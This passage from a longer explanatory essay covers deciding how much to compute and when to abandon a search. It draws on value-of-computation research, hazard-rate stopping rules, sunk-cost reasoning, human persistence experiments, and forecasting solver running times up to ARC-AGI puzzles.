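This limits the average, but a particular run can go on much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. A success followed by a failure returns it to the beliefs it started with, and this can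 happen any number of times. The agent may therefore use more computation than the decision is worth without having made a mistake. It cannot recover the computation it has already used, and whenever it is back at its starting beliefs, the next simulation is worth as much as the first.

In a similar problem, the uncertain option could have any success rate between 0 and 1, all equally likely at the start. Each further simulation shifts the estimate less, until no single result could matter enough to justify running another. If the alternative has a known success rate, the best policy runs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the utility given up to run one simulation, as a fraction of the value of a success. When *c* is 0.001, the limit is 247. All these results assume that every computation produces an output, so they don't determine how long to wait for a search that may never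 succeed.

### Simulations and slot machines

Many programs choose their computations with methods designed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. UCT, an algorithm used in successful Go programs, chooses the next move to simulate much as the gambler would choose a machine.

Hay and colleagues argue that the analogy between simulating moves and playing slot machines is wrong. Every play of a slot machine wins or loses money, so the gambler has good reason to avoid a machine that seems to pay badly. But simulating a bad chess move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore spend too few simulations on moves that look poor but might turn out to be the best. They also have no rule for stopping, since they are designed for a gambler who never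 stops playing.

In a standard version of the bandit problem, the gambler can score each machine based only on its own record and always play the highest-scoring one. Hay and colleagues prove by example that no such scores exist in general for choosing computations. One option in their example is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either reduces the agent's total reward by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third, safe option.

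If the safe option is worth 0, the agent should first investigate the uncertain option with the lower average. That plan is worth 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with the other uncertain option. If the safe option is worth 1, the order reverses: starting with the lower-average option is worth about 1.14, and starting with the other is worth about 1.20. The agent has learned nothing new about either uncertain option, but the order changes because it now has a good option to fall back on, so discovering that the 0.25-or-1.75 option is worth only 0.25 would change its choice.

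Hay and colleagues propose a compromise between looking one step ahead and solving the whole problem. Their "blinkered" policy evaluates any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. It would find the right plan for the knight and the pawn, since both questions concern B. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the other methods they compared. The one-step rule did badly when the penalty for each computation was small, because soon no single result could change its choice.

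The Go program had no prior probabilities to work with, so it used upper bounds on the value of further simulations. It stopped simulating when the bound fell below a threshold and saved the remaining simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations allotted per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against the same program using UCT, far more than chance would explain. The new rule governed only the choice among immediate moves, and UCT still directed the search beyond them.

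Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, points out another simplification in this earlier work, which treats each immediate move as having a fixed value. The value of a move also depends on how well the player will be able to think later. A chess player who is short of time may be right to avoid a complicated position that they would welcome with another hour to think. Sezener therefore defines one value for an agent that will do no further computation and another for an agent that can compute without limit, with real players falling somewhere between the two.

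### Learning what computations are worth

Working backwards through every possible state quickly becomes impractical, and calculating the value of a computation takes time of its own. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, instead estimate the value from quantities that are easier to calculate. If the agent can always continue after a computation, the benefit must be at least that of stopping after one step and at most that of knowing everything. They approximate the value by a mixture:

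V ≈ w₁ × (benefit of one step) + w₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × (cost of one step)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The weight on cost, w₄, is at least 1 because one computation may lead to others that also have costs. A learning procedure tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps the weights that give the highest reward after subtracting costs.

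In the knight and pawn example, one step has no benefit and knowing everything has a benefit of 0.75. Setting w₂ to 1 and w₄ to 1.5 therefore gives 0.75 − 1.5*c*, the exact value of the best plan.

Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on a program that had to predict a yes-or-no outcome and could request up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, each for a small penalty. The program gained 1 point for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one. At every penalty tested, the learned rule scored within about 5% of the best possible policy. It did about 20% better on average than a rule that looked only one step ahead. The gap between the two rules closed as the penalty rose, because looking one step ahead is enough when only one observation is worth making.

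The next tests involved choosing among two to five options and planning a route through a branching tree of rewards. The table gives average rewards after subtracting the penalty for computation. Callaway and colleagues divided the planning scores by the number of steps in the route.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | Known only for small trees |
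| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On trees small enough to solve exactly, the learned mixture earned 98.4% of the best possible reward. It beat the blinkered policy at planning, where one computation can affect the value of many routes. In choosing among options, a general-purpose deep learning method scored only 0.58 despite training on far more examples. The three benefit measures apparently contain much of what a learner would otherwise have to discover.

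Callaway and colleagues also imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, while failing to evacuate one that suffers major damage costs 20, so evacuating is better when the risk of major damage is above 5%. The manager initially puts the risk at 10% for each city and can run slow simulations of the storm's effects.

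The one-step rule fails here too. If a city is unharmed in one simulation, its estimated risk falls to exactly 5%. Evacuating and waiting then have equal expected costs, so the rule assigns the simulation no value. A second favourable simulation would lower the risk to about 3.3%, and the manager could then choose not to evacuate, at an expected cost of 0.67 instead of 1.

The learned rule generally led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10, and largest when the simulations were of medium length. If each simulation took 16 hours, the manager would have time for only one, and no single simulation could improve the decision. Choosing a simulation took only a few milliseconds. But equal division is easy to beat, and the scenario was hypothetical. The rule also requires an exact model of how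 each computation will change the agent's beliefs. The time needed to calculate the benefit of knowing everything exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* applied reinforcement learning to the board game Hex. Starting from UCT's rule for choosing simulations, the learning process found rules that led to better play than UCT when the program could run only a few simulations. Farquhar's *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (2004) gives some reason not to expect too much from such rules. In tests on sliding-tile puzzles and grid problems, better ways of turning search results into a decision brought the largest gains, while better choices of what to compute and when to stop brought more modest ones.

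### When free thinking can hurt

In every example so far, the benefit of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is zero or more. Good proved in 1967 that this holds more generally, since an agent cannot lower its expected utility by looking at free information before it decides. Whatever the player learns about B, they can still play A, so their best choice after each result is at least as good as A. The same is true on average over all the results. The information has positive value if at least one possible result would make the player strictly prefer another move.

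The proof assumes that the agent's current estimates equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later. Logical inductors approach this in the long run, but a bounded agent may violate it at any given time. Suppose the player tends to overlook the opponent's defences, so that B is really worth 45 whenever the analysis puts it at 65. Half the time, a player who trusts the analysis gives up 50 points for 45, which is an average loss of 2.5 points even if the analysis takes no time. A player who knew about the bias would correct for it and lose nothing.

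Good's theorem also assumes that the options are worth the same whether or not the agent looks. In a game, an opponent who sees the player think for a long time may become more careful. This is an ordinary consequence of thinking, and the player can include it in C(S). An opponent who predicts the thinking in advance raises a harder problem.

Suppose the analysis of B uses no resources, but the opponent has studied the player's program and predicts before the game whether it will run the analysis. If the opponent expects it to, they prepare especially well, which lowers the value of both moves by 10 points. If the predictions are always right, a program that runs the analysis earns 57.5 − 10, or 47.5 points on average. A program that moves at once earns 50, so running the analysis loses 2.5 points even though the analysis is accurate.

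Decision theorists disagree about what the program should do once the opponent has made the prediction. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on what it expects a person to choose. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. Under this theory, the program should run the analysis, because doing so cannot change the opponent's preparation and adds 7.5 points whether or not the opponent has prepared. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome the agent should expect given that it takes the action. Under this theory, the program should move immediately, because running the analysis is a sure sign that the opponent has prepared.

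Good's theorem still holds on the causal view, because it holds separately for each prediction the opponent might have made. Yet programs that reason this way get lower payoffs against such an opponent. If the player can choose the program before the opponent studies it, the choice affects the prediction, so both theories recommend a program that moves at once.

The opponent also has to predict each kind of program correctly more than 87.5% of the time for moving at once to earn more than running the analysis. At 80% accuracy, running the analysis earns 49.5 points on average and moving at once earns 48.

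## When to abandon a search that may lead nowhere

An agent can estimate in advance whether a computation is worth running if it knows that the computation will return some result. But many searches return nothing until they succeed, and some never succeed, so the agent has to keep deciding whether to continue while the search runs.

Suppose a contest awards 100 points for finding a route shorter than a given length through a large maze. An agent has one search method and thinks there is a 50% chance that it can find such a route. If it can, its hazard rate is 0.1 per hour. The hazard rate is the chance that a search succeeds in the next unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet, so a working method has about a 1% chance of finding the route in the next six minutes. The agent loses 2 points for each hour it searches.

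Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos (2019) call tasks like this "make-or-break" because only success is rewarded, and the reward is large. One of their examples is applying for a research grant. They contrast such tasks with safe alternatives, such as waged work, where the return on effort is more predictable. The 2 points an hour could be what the agent gives up by not doing such work.

### How failure lowers the odds

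Let p₀ be the agent's initial probability that the method can succeed, h its hazard rate if it can, V the payoff and c the hourly cost. A method that can succeed will still have found nothing after t hours with probability e^(−ht), while a dead end is certain to have found nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method can succeed after t hours of failure is

p(t) = p₀e^(−ht) / (p₀e^(−ht) + 1 − p₀)

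The odds are easier to follow than p, because t hours of failed search multiply them by e^(−ht). They start at 1 to 1, fall to 1 to 2 after about 6.9 hours, and reach 1 to 4 (p = 0.2) after about 13.9 hours.

In a short time dt, the search succeeds with probability p × h × dt and costs c × dt. The agent should continue while p × h × V is greater than c and stop when p falls to c/(hV). Here that threshold is 2/(0.1 × 100), or 0.2, which p reaches after 13.9 hours.

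An agent that follows this rule finds the route 37.5% of the time. It searches for the full 13.9 hours if the method is a dead end and for 7.5 hours on average if it isn't, so it spends 21.4 points on average and has an expected net gain of about 16 points. For a time limit of t hours, the expected net gain is 40(1 − e^(−t/10)) − t. Stopping about four hours too early or too late loses less than one point, but a limit of 39 hours reduces the gain to about zero, and an agent without a limit would search forever half the time.

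Under this rule, the agent considers only the next moment, which can make it stop too early when computations are useful only in combination, as with the knight and the pawn. That can't happen here, because p × h × V only falls while the search fails. If the next minute of searching isn't worthwhile, no later minute will be, and neither will any series of minutes. The search therefore meets Hay and colleagues' condition for safely looking only one step ahead.

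An agent should not always spend longer on a faster method. If the hazard rate, the hourly rate at which a working method succeeds, were 0.2, the agent should give up after 11 hours, because a working method would probably have succeeded by then. If the rate were 0.05, it should give up after 8.1 hours, because the chance of success in each further hour would be too low to justify continuing. At 0.04 or below, the agent should not start the search.

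The agent's initial probability also matters a great deal. If the true chance is 50%, an agent that began with that estimate would have an expected gain of 16.1 points. One that began at 80% would search for 27.7 hours before giving up, which would reduce its expected gain to 9.8. One that began at 30% would give up after 5.4 hours and have an expected gain of 11.3.

Economists call a close relative of this model the exponential bandit, from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* by Cripps, Keller and Rady. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) describes a version in which one person repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one. A good risky option produces rewards at random times, and a bad one never does. Hudja and Woods compare the person to an oil executive deciding how long to keep drilling without finding oil. Once the person switches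 to the safe option, they should never switch back, since they learn nothing more about the risky one. A good risky option keeps producing rewards after the first success, so V has to include the later rewards. Cripps and colleagues studied groups whose members learn from each other's attempts. Each member would rather leave the searching to others, so the group explores too little.

### A search that shows nothing for ten hours

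Now suppose the method takes exactly ten hours if it works, and shows nothing before then. The other numbers stay the same. The full search earns 50 points on average and uses 20, so its expected net gain at the start is 30.

The search cannot succeed in its first hour, so an agent that considered only the next hour would never begin. Nine hours without a result tell the agent nothing, because a method that works looks the same as one that doesn't until the tenth hour. Over those nine hours, the probability of success stays at 50% while the points the agent must still spend to finish fall from 20 to 2.

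| Hours without success | Steady hazard: chance the method can work | Steady hazard: value of continuing | Ten-hour method: chance it can work | Ten-hour method: value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.1 | 50% | 30 |
| 5 | 38% | 6.7 | 50% | 40 |
| 9 | 29% | 2.0 | 50% | 48 |
| Just over 10 | 27% | 1.2 | 0% | 0 |
| 13.9 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

After nine hours, both agents have searched without success and spent 18 points. One should be close to giving up, while the other has a better reason to continue than when it started, because their hazard rates change differently over time. When the hazard rate changes, an agent should continue if there is any later stopping time for which the expected reward exceeds the points it expects to spend from now until then.

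Searching a fixed set of places falls between these two cases. In Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, a person looks for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. If L₀ is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and n is the number of drawers, then after i empty drawers

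chance that it is in the desk = L₀(n − i)/(n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀/(n − iL₀)

A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. This is the same as having a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and knowing that the letter is in one of the ten. Each empty drawer leaves fewer places for the letter to be, which raises the chance that it is in the next one. The two locked drawers also make up a growing share of those places, which lowers the chance that further searching will find it.

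If the letter is worth 100 points and opening a drawer deducts 12, the full search is worthwhile even though neither of the first two drawers is worth opening on its own. The searcher opens 5.2 drawers on average, for a deduction of 62.4 points, and finds the letter 80% of the time, so the expected gain is 17.6 points. Each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold the letter, so a person who is right to start should continue until the letter turns up or no drawers are left.

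Falk and colleagues found that few people see both effects. They gave 61 students versions of this problem and of an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus. Only 12 students said that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and none of those asked for numbers got them all right. In about two thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the two chances stayed fixed. In another group, 18 of 54 people solved the version with locked drawers, but none of them then solved the bus problem. People who misjudge these chances may quit a search of this kind just before the steps most likely to succeed, or continue one that has become hopeless.

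The hazard rate can also fall over time, even without dead ends. Suppose the method always finds a route eventually, but half of all mazes are easy, with a hazard rate of 1 per hour, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.01. After 4.6 hours of failure, the agent can be about 99% sure that it has a hard maze. The expected return has dropped to 2 points an hour, so the agent should give up. A hard maze would take another 100 hours on average and use up 200 points to win 100.

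Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, reach a very different conclusion about a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so. The maze agent has a single method with a fixed hourly cost, whereas this researcher can change what they fund. A simpler case shows how adjusting spending can remove the reason to quit. Suppose each time the maze agent halved its search speed, its hourly cost dropped to a quarter of what it was. However low p fell, the agent could search slowly enough to make continuing worthwhile.

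### When some answers are better than others

A search often produces several plans of varying quality, and the agent can keep the best. Russell's formula for the benefit of analysing another move also gives the expected improvement from drawing one more plan, with the best plan so far as the favourite. The agent should stop when this improvement falls to the number of points lost by drawing. Suppose plans are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points and each draw loses 2 points. If the best plan is worth 60, another draw improves it by 8 points on average. At 80 the expected improvement is exactly 2, so the agent should take the first plan worth 80 or more. On average, this takes five draws and produces a plan worth 90, or 80 after subtracting the points lost by drawing. Looking one draw ahead is again enough, because the best plan so far never gets worse and so the expected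 improvement never rises.

Economists use the same rule for job seekers, who should accept the first offer above a threshold called the reservation wage. A wider spread of offers raises the threshold, since the seeker can turn down the bad ones. If plans ranged only from 40 to 60, still averaging 50, the agent should settle for one worth about 51. Simon called taking the first option that is good enough "satisficing", and here the cost of looking further determines what counts as good enough.

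If the agent knows the distribution, ten poor plans in a row give it no reason to stop, since the next draw is as promising as the first. If it does not know the distribution, the poor plans are evidence that the method rarely produces good ones, so they lower the value of another draw, much as failure lowered p in the maze.

Repeated sampling has diminishing returns because a new plan helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. When draws are independent and from the same distribution, the hundredth has only a 1% chance of being the best so far. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so the 90 draws after the first 10 bring a larger improvement than the next 900.

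For many other distributions, the expected best grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of draws, so doubling the effort adds at most a roughly constant amount. The exceptions are heavy-tailed distributions, in which a rare plan can be many times better than the rest. In one standard case, a hundred times as many draws makes the expected best about ten times as good. All of this assumes the agent can recognise the best plan. If its judgements are noisy, more draws also give it more chances to pick a plan that only looks good.

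### Effort already spent

None of these stopping rules includes the resources the agent has already spent. Continuing a search because of spent resources that can't be recovered is the sunk cost error. But past work can still affect the work that remains.

The writer Scott H. Young (2025) describes a student who has finished three years of an accounting degree but would now rather study engineering. The student can't recover those three years, but because of them an accounting degree is one year away, while an engineering degree would take four. The student may therefore be right to finish the accounting degree despite preferring engineering. Young also describes a founder who has spent three years on a business that still looks at least three years from success. The founder has much less reason to continue, because the same past effort has not brought success close.

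The ten-hour search shows how this can justify finishing a search that was a mistake to start. Suppose the method has only a 10% chance of working. The full search uses 20 points for an expected return of 10, so the agent should not start. If it starts anyway and realises its mistake after six hours, it should finish, because the remaining hours use only 8 points for the same expected return. If it realises after four hours, it should quit, because finishing would use another 12 points.

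In the search with a steady hazard rate, past hours don't bring the end any closer. They matter only as evidence, and that evidence favors stopping. An agent that continues at the fifteenth hour because it has already spent 30 points is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

An agent can check for the sunk-cost error by imagining that someone else takes over the search now, knowing everything the agent has learned but having spent no time or effort on it. If the newcomer should quit, so should the agent. An observer can't tell from persistence alone whether the agent is making a mistake, without also knowing how the agent expects the hazard rate to change.

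### How people decide to quit

To measure whether people persist too long, researchers need a task with a known best policy. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues built one in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*. Each participant gets 100 button presses. Each button has its own unknown probability of giving a point when pressed, and participants are told that all probabilities are equally likely. They can swap the current button for a new one at any time without penalty, but can never get the old one back.

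The best policy is never to leave a button that has not yet failed, and always to leave one that has failed at least as often as it has succeeded. Otherwise, the decision depends on how many presses remain. After two successes and one failure, the person should leave if at least 12 presses remain. After four successes and one failure, they should leave if at least 94 remain. So a person whose first button succeeds four times and then fails, with 95 presses left, should leave it even though it has worked 80% of the time. In 10,000 simulated runs, following the best policy meant trying about nine buttons on average, and around 85% of the points came from the most productive button.

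Sukhov and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 3,632 people online, paid them a cent a point, and analysed the results of 3,390. Participants came close to the best policy in some respects. When a button had never failed, they kept it at least 97% of the time, and they tried an average of 7.7 to 10.7 buttons, depending on the experimental group.

Participants were slow to leave bad buttons. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, they still kept it in close to half of cases, although under the best policy they would already have dropped it. They abandoned almost 97% of losing buttons before the gap reached five. These figures may slightly understate how long people persisted, because the analysis excluded anyone who stayed with a button until its failures exceeded its successes by 20 or more.

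People also gave too little weight to how many presses remained. Under the best policy, a person becomes more likely to keep a button with a mixed record as the presses run out, because there are fewer chances left to benefit from a better one. Participants instead became slightly more likely to leave such buttons near the end.

Swapping was free, so people did not persist to avoid a fee. Sukhov and colleagues suggest sunk costs, optimism and neglect of what other buttons might have yielded as possible reasons, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

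*Exploration versus exploitation* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) tested the exponential bandit, in which people decide how long to stay with a risky option that might never pay before switching to a safe one. It found the opposite error, with people typically giving up earlier than the theory predicts. They responded in the right direction to changes in the initial probability and in the safe reward, but not strongly enough. Risk aversion did not seem to explain the results, which were consistent with people having wrong beliefs about what exploration would bring.

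The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what quitting leads to. Leaving a button means trying something unknown, while leaving the risky option means settling for something known. In both experiments, people favored the more familiar choice too much, either by staying with it too long or by moving to it too soon. This can't be a general rule, though, because Hudja and Woods report in their survey that people explore too much when they have several unknown options and can go back and forth between them.

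In the experiments in *Knowing When to Move On*, people chose how long to spend on a perceptual task before leaving it, and their choices were highly efficient. To choose well, they had to know how their performance changed with time and what they would lose by failing. Long experience with perceptual tasks may give people a good sense of how their performance changes with time, but the maze agent has no such experience with an unfamiliar method.

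### Points not yet considered

An agent may also be unsure whether to stop deliberating when it already has a verdict. The chess player prefers one move to another, but a point they haven't thought of could reverse the preference. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) proposes stopping once an unconsidered point is unlikely to change the verdict.

West considers how to choose actions for the good they do when many of their consequences have not occurred to the person choosing. Someone may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in bad factory-farm conditions per calorie of meat. They may still not have connected the two facts and seen that a campaign against beef could increase the days animals spend in those conditions. DiGiovanni argues that each such discovery suggests more remain, so people should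 suspend judgement. West replies by treating the unnoticed considerations as unfinished calculation and trying to estimate how much they could still matter.

Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better one option is than the other. Let R be the expected square of the distance between v and the estimate the agent would reach after unlimited thought. If the agent cannot predict the direction in which further thought will move its estimate, then a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

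chance of reversal ≤ R/(R + v²)

Suppose the first three things the player considers move the estimate by 8, 5.7 and 4 points. The squares of these changes are about 64, 32 and 16. If they keep halving, the remaining squares will add up to 16, which is R. If v is now 12, the chance of reversal is at most 16/(16 + 12²), or 10%. If the fourth thing moved the estimate by 8 points again, it would break the pattern, and the player would have to raise R and think for longer.

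West cites Stockfish, the leading chess engine, which searches for longer when its top move keeps changing. In his example, it switches moves on the 16th round of search, switches back on the 18th, and stops on the 20th. The commenter Pedro Afonso objected that such rules work because developers tune engines on large numbers of games, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West replied that the inequality holds for every distribution, but accepted that the estimate of R does not. He suggested running an engine with different settings to see how much its play depends on careful tuning.

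The estimate of R rests on West's claim that people tend to think of the most important points first, as judged by their own model of the world. His evidence is that it is hard to find cases where people noticed a decisive point only after long deliberation, though they could have worked it out earlier. He admits that a persuasive set of cases is hard to assemble. Any such set would also omit points that nobody ever noticed. His chess example shows that the order also depends on skill. A beginner first sees that a bishop can win a pawn, and only later, if at all, that a pin makes the capture a blunder.

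A small chance of reversal isn't always a reason to stop, either. A 1% chance of avoiding a disaster may be worth hours of thought, while a reversal between two nearly equal options may be likely but gain almost nothing. The same two quantities also limit the expected gain from all further thought to (√(R + v²) − v)/2. For the player with v at 12 and R at 16, this is about 0.3 points, so they should stop if further thought would lose them more than that. Stated this way, the proposal agrees with the value of computation.

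The rule still fails if the agent infers R from recent changes in its estimate and the search reveals nothing until the end. In the earlier example, the player chooses between move A, worth 50, and a sacrifice B, which analysis is equally likely to show is worth 25 or 65. Here v is 5 and R is 400, so the limit on the gain is 7.8 points, close to the true figure of 7.5. If the analysis takes ten hours and reveals nothing until it finishes, the player's estimate will be unchanged after nine. A player who took this as a sign that little was left to discover would set R near zero and stop, an hour before a result with an even chance of showing that B is better.

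## Signs during a search that it will succeed or fail

In the maze search with a steady hazard rate, the agent's only evidence was that it had not found a route yet. Most searches provide more evidence than that. A solver can count how often it has backtracked, and a program that reasons in text can check whether its provisional answer is still changing. An agent can use such a sign to revise its forecast if it knows how often the sign appears in successful runs and in failed ones.

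### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose a search has a 50% chance of success, success is worth 100 points, and finishing the search would use 15 points. At this stage, a warning sign appears in 80% of runs that would fail and 10% of runs that would succeed. In 100 runs, the agent would see the sign in 40 of the 50 that would fail and 5 of the 50 that would succeed. Once the sign appears, the chance of success is 5 in 45, or about 11%. Continuing would return about 11 points on average and use 15, so the agent should stop.

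The sign lowers the forecast from 50% to 11%, but having it available adds only 1.75 points to the expected value of the search. An agent without the sign always continues and gains 35 points on average, while an agent with it gains 36.75. Each justified stop saves 15 points, but each false alarm loses 85, because the agent saves 15 points and gives up a payoff of 100. Over 100 runs, 40 justified stops save 600 points and 5 false alarms lose 425, for a net gain of 175. Even a perfect sign would add only 7.5 points, because it would save 15 points in only half of the runs.

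Let p be the initial chance of success, a and b the shares of successful and doomed runs that show the sign, V the payoff and c the remaining cost. If the agent would otherwise continue, stopping on the sign adds

(1 − p) × b × c − p × a × (V − c)

The agent should ignore the sign when quitting in response to it would lower the expected payoff. This is the case if the remaining cost is 10 points, since an 11% chance of 100 points is still worth more than that. Quitting when the sign appears adds 8.5 points on average if 30 points are left to spend, and 17.5 if 50 are left. Beyond 50, an agent that couldn't check for the sign would quit anyway. Checking then helps because the sign's absence raises the chance of success to 82%, which can make it worth continuing.

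A sign is therefore worth most when the decision is close and many points are still to be spent. An unreliable early sign can be worth more than an accurate late one. The unreliable sign here adds 8.5 points when 30 are still to be spent, while a perfect sign adds 2.5 when 5 are left. Looking for a sign also uses points, so in the original case the agent should not look if looking uses more than 1.75.

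### Performance profiles

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer ready whenever the agent stops it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. The agent can forecast the improvement from a performance profile, a curve of average answer quality against running time on past problems.

Suppose a route planner's routes are on average 20% longer than the shortest route after one minute of planning, 12% after two, 8% after three and 6% after four. The agent loses one point for each percent of extra length and three points for each minute of planning. The third minute reduces the loss from extra length by 4 points and the fourth by only 2, so the agent should stop after three minutes, with a total loss of 17 points.

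An agent can do better by also looking at how the current run is going. Suppose that after two minutes half of the runs are 4% above the shortest length and half are 20% above it. The good runs improve to 3% in the third minute and 2.5% in the fourth, while the poor ones improve to 13% and then 9.5%. The averages are the same as before, but the agent should now stop the good runs after two minutes and give the poor ones four. Its average loss falls from 17 to 15.75. In practice the agent doesn't know the shortest length, so it has to judge the current route by a substitute, such as a quickly calculated lower bound on the length or the time since the last improvement.

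A smooth profile can also mislead about a single run. In the steady-hazard search, the share of runs that have found a route rises smoothly, from 20% after five hours to 32% after ten. But each run has no route until it succeeds, so the agent has no current answer to judge its progress by.

### Estimating the size of the tree

An agent that searches a tree of partial solutions may be able to estimate how long the whole search would take. In 1975 the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed doing this by sampling. A probe starts at the root of the tree, counts the possible first steps, d₁, and picks one at random. From there it counts the possible next steps, d₂, picks again, and goes on until no step remains. The estimated number of positions in the tree is

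1 + d₁ + d₁d₂ + d₁d₂d₃ + …

The average over many probes approaches the true size. For example, a probe reaches a given position at the third level with probability 1/(d₁d₂d₃), and when it does, it counts d₁d₂d₃ positions. Each position therefore adds 1 to the average. If the estimate is 10 billion positions and the program can examine a million each second, the full search will take nearly three hours.

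An estimate from a few probes can be badly wrong. Suppose the root has ten branches, nine of which end at once, while the tenth leads to 999 further positions in a regular pattern. The tree has 1,010 positions. A probe into one of the short branches gives an estimate of 11, and a probe into the long one gives 10,001. The estimates are right on average, but five probes have a 59% chance of missing the long branch. The agent would then conclude that the search is trivial. Knuth also allowed probes to favour branches that look large, as long as the estimate corrects for the altered probabilities.

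In the maze, an estimate from early probes may overstate the work, because the method that drops overlong partial routes can drop more of them once it has found a good complete route. The size of the tree determines how long a full search takes, but a program that needs only one solution may find it anywhere from the first branch to the last.

### Predicting a solver's running time

Another approach is to learn the signs from past runs. Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, a paper first presented in 2001, did this for programs that complete Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. They made each puzzle by erasing cells from a complete square, so every puzzle had a solution. The squares had 34 rows and 34 columns, and the puzzles for one of the two solvers typically had 380 blank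 cells.

That solver was a specialised program for Latin squares. The other, Satz-Rand, solves general logic problems, so the researchers translated the puzzle into one. Both solvers make some choices at random, so two runs on the same puzzle can take very different times. The researchers recorded each run up to its first 1,000 choice points, where the solver has to guess instead of deducing the next step. They tracked properties of the puzzle, such as how evenly the remaining blanks were spread over rows and columns, and of the search, such as the depth of the tree and the number of backtracks. They summarised each property by its average, extremes and rate of change, which gave more than 120 variables per solver.

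A learning program predicted from these whether the run would take more or less time than the median. For the specialised solver, it learned from 4,000 runs and was tested on 1,000 others. The table compares its accuracy with that of a forecast based only on the overall distribution of running times.

| Solver | Runs | Learned forecast | Overall distribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | One puzzle, repeated | 96.3% | 48.9% |
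| Specialised | Many puzzles | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| General | One puzzle, repeated | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| General | Many puzzles | 71.5% | 52.6% |

The 96.3% accuracy was exceptional, since Horvitz and colleagues averaged 81.2% when they repeated that experiment on ten more puzzles, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. These models also learned from thousands of completed runs on the same puzzle they were tested on, which an agent that needs a puzzle solved only once doesn't have. The models trained across many puzzles are closer to that agent's situation. If a forecast is right 71.5% of the time for both long and short runs, a prediction of "long" raises the odds of a long run from even to about 2.5 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 at 96.3% accuracy.

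Puzzles with evenly spread blanks are harder, so it makes sense that runs in which the blanks stayed evenly spread tended to be long. Short runs went deep in every part of the search tree. Their average depth also rose and fell often, but the researchers could not explain why. The general solver's features captured less of the structure of Latin squares, which probably explains its weaker result on a single puzzle.

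Accounting for the time already spent also improved the forecasts, at least in the later stages. In one data set, the median run took nearly 18,000 choice points and the original model was 79.3% accurate. Separate models for runs that had already passed 5,000, 8,000 and 11,000 choice points were 77.9%, 79.9% and 85.0% accurate. An agent could switch from one model to the next as a run goes on, and use the forecasts to decide when to restart the solver with new random choices. But because every puzzle had a solution, the experiments only tested forecasts of how long a search would take to succeed, not whether it would succeed.

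### Signs halfway through an ARC-AGI puzzle

Most runs on the ARC-AGI puzzles fail, which makes the puzzles a better test of that second question. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Pendharkar (2026) examined the grids that two simple programs had produced halfway through their attempts, in *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI*.

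Both programs build solutions from a fixed library of grid transformations. The first uses beam search, which applies every transformation to each of its current grids and keeps the most promising few. The second uses a randomised depth-first search, which follows one path at a time and backs up when it runs out of budget. Pendharkar ran each program in 28 configurations on two sets of 400 puzzles, for a total of 44,800 runs. On the second set, beam search succeeded in 2.4% of runs and depth-first search in 0.8%.

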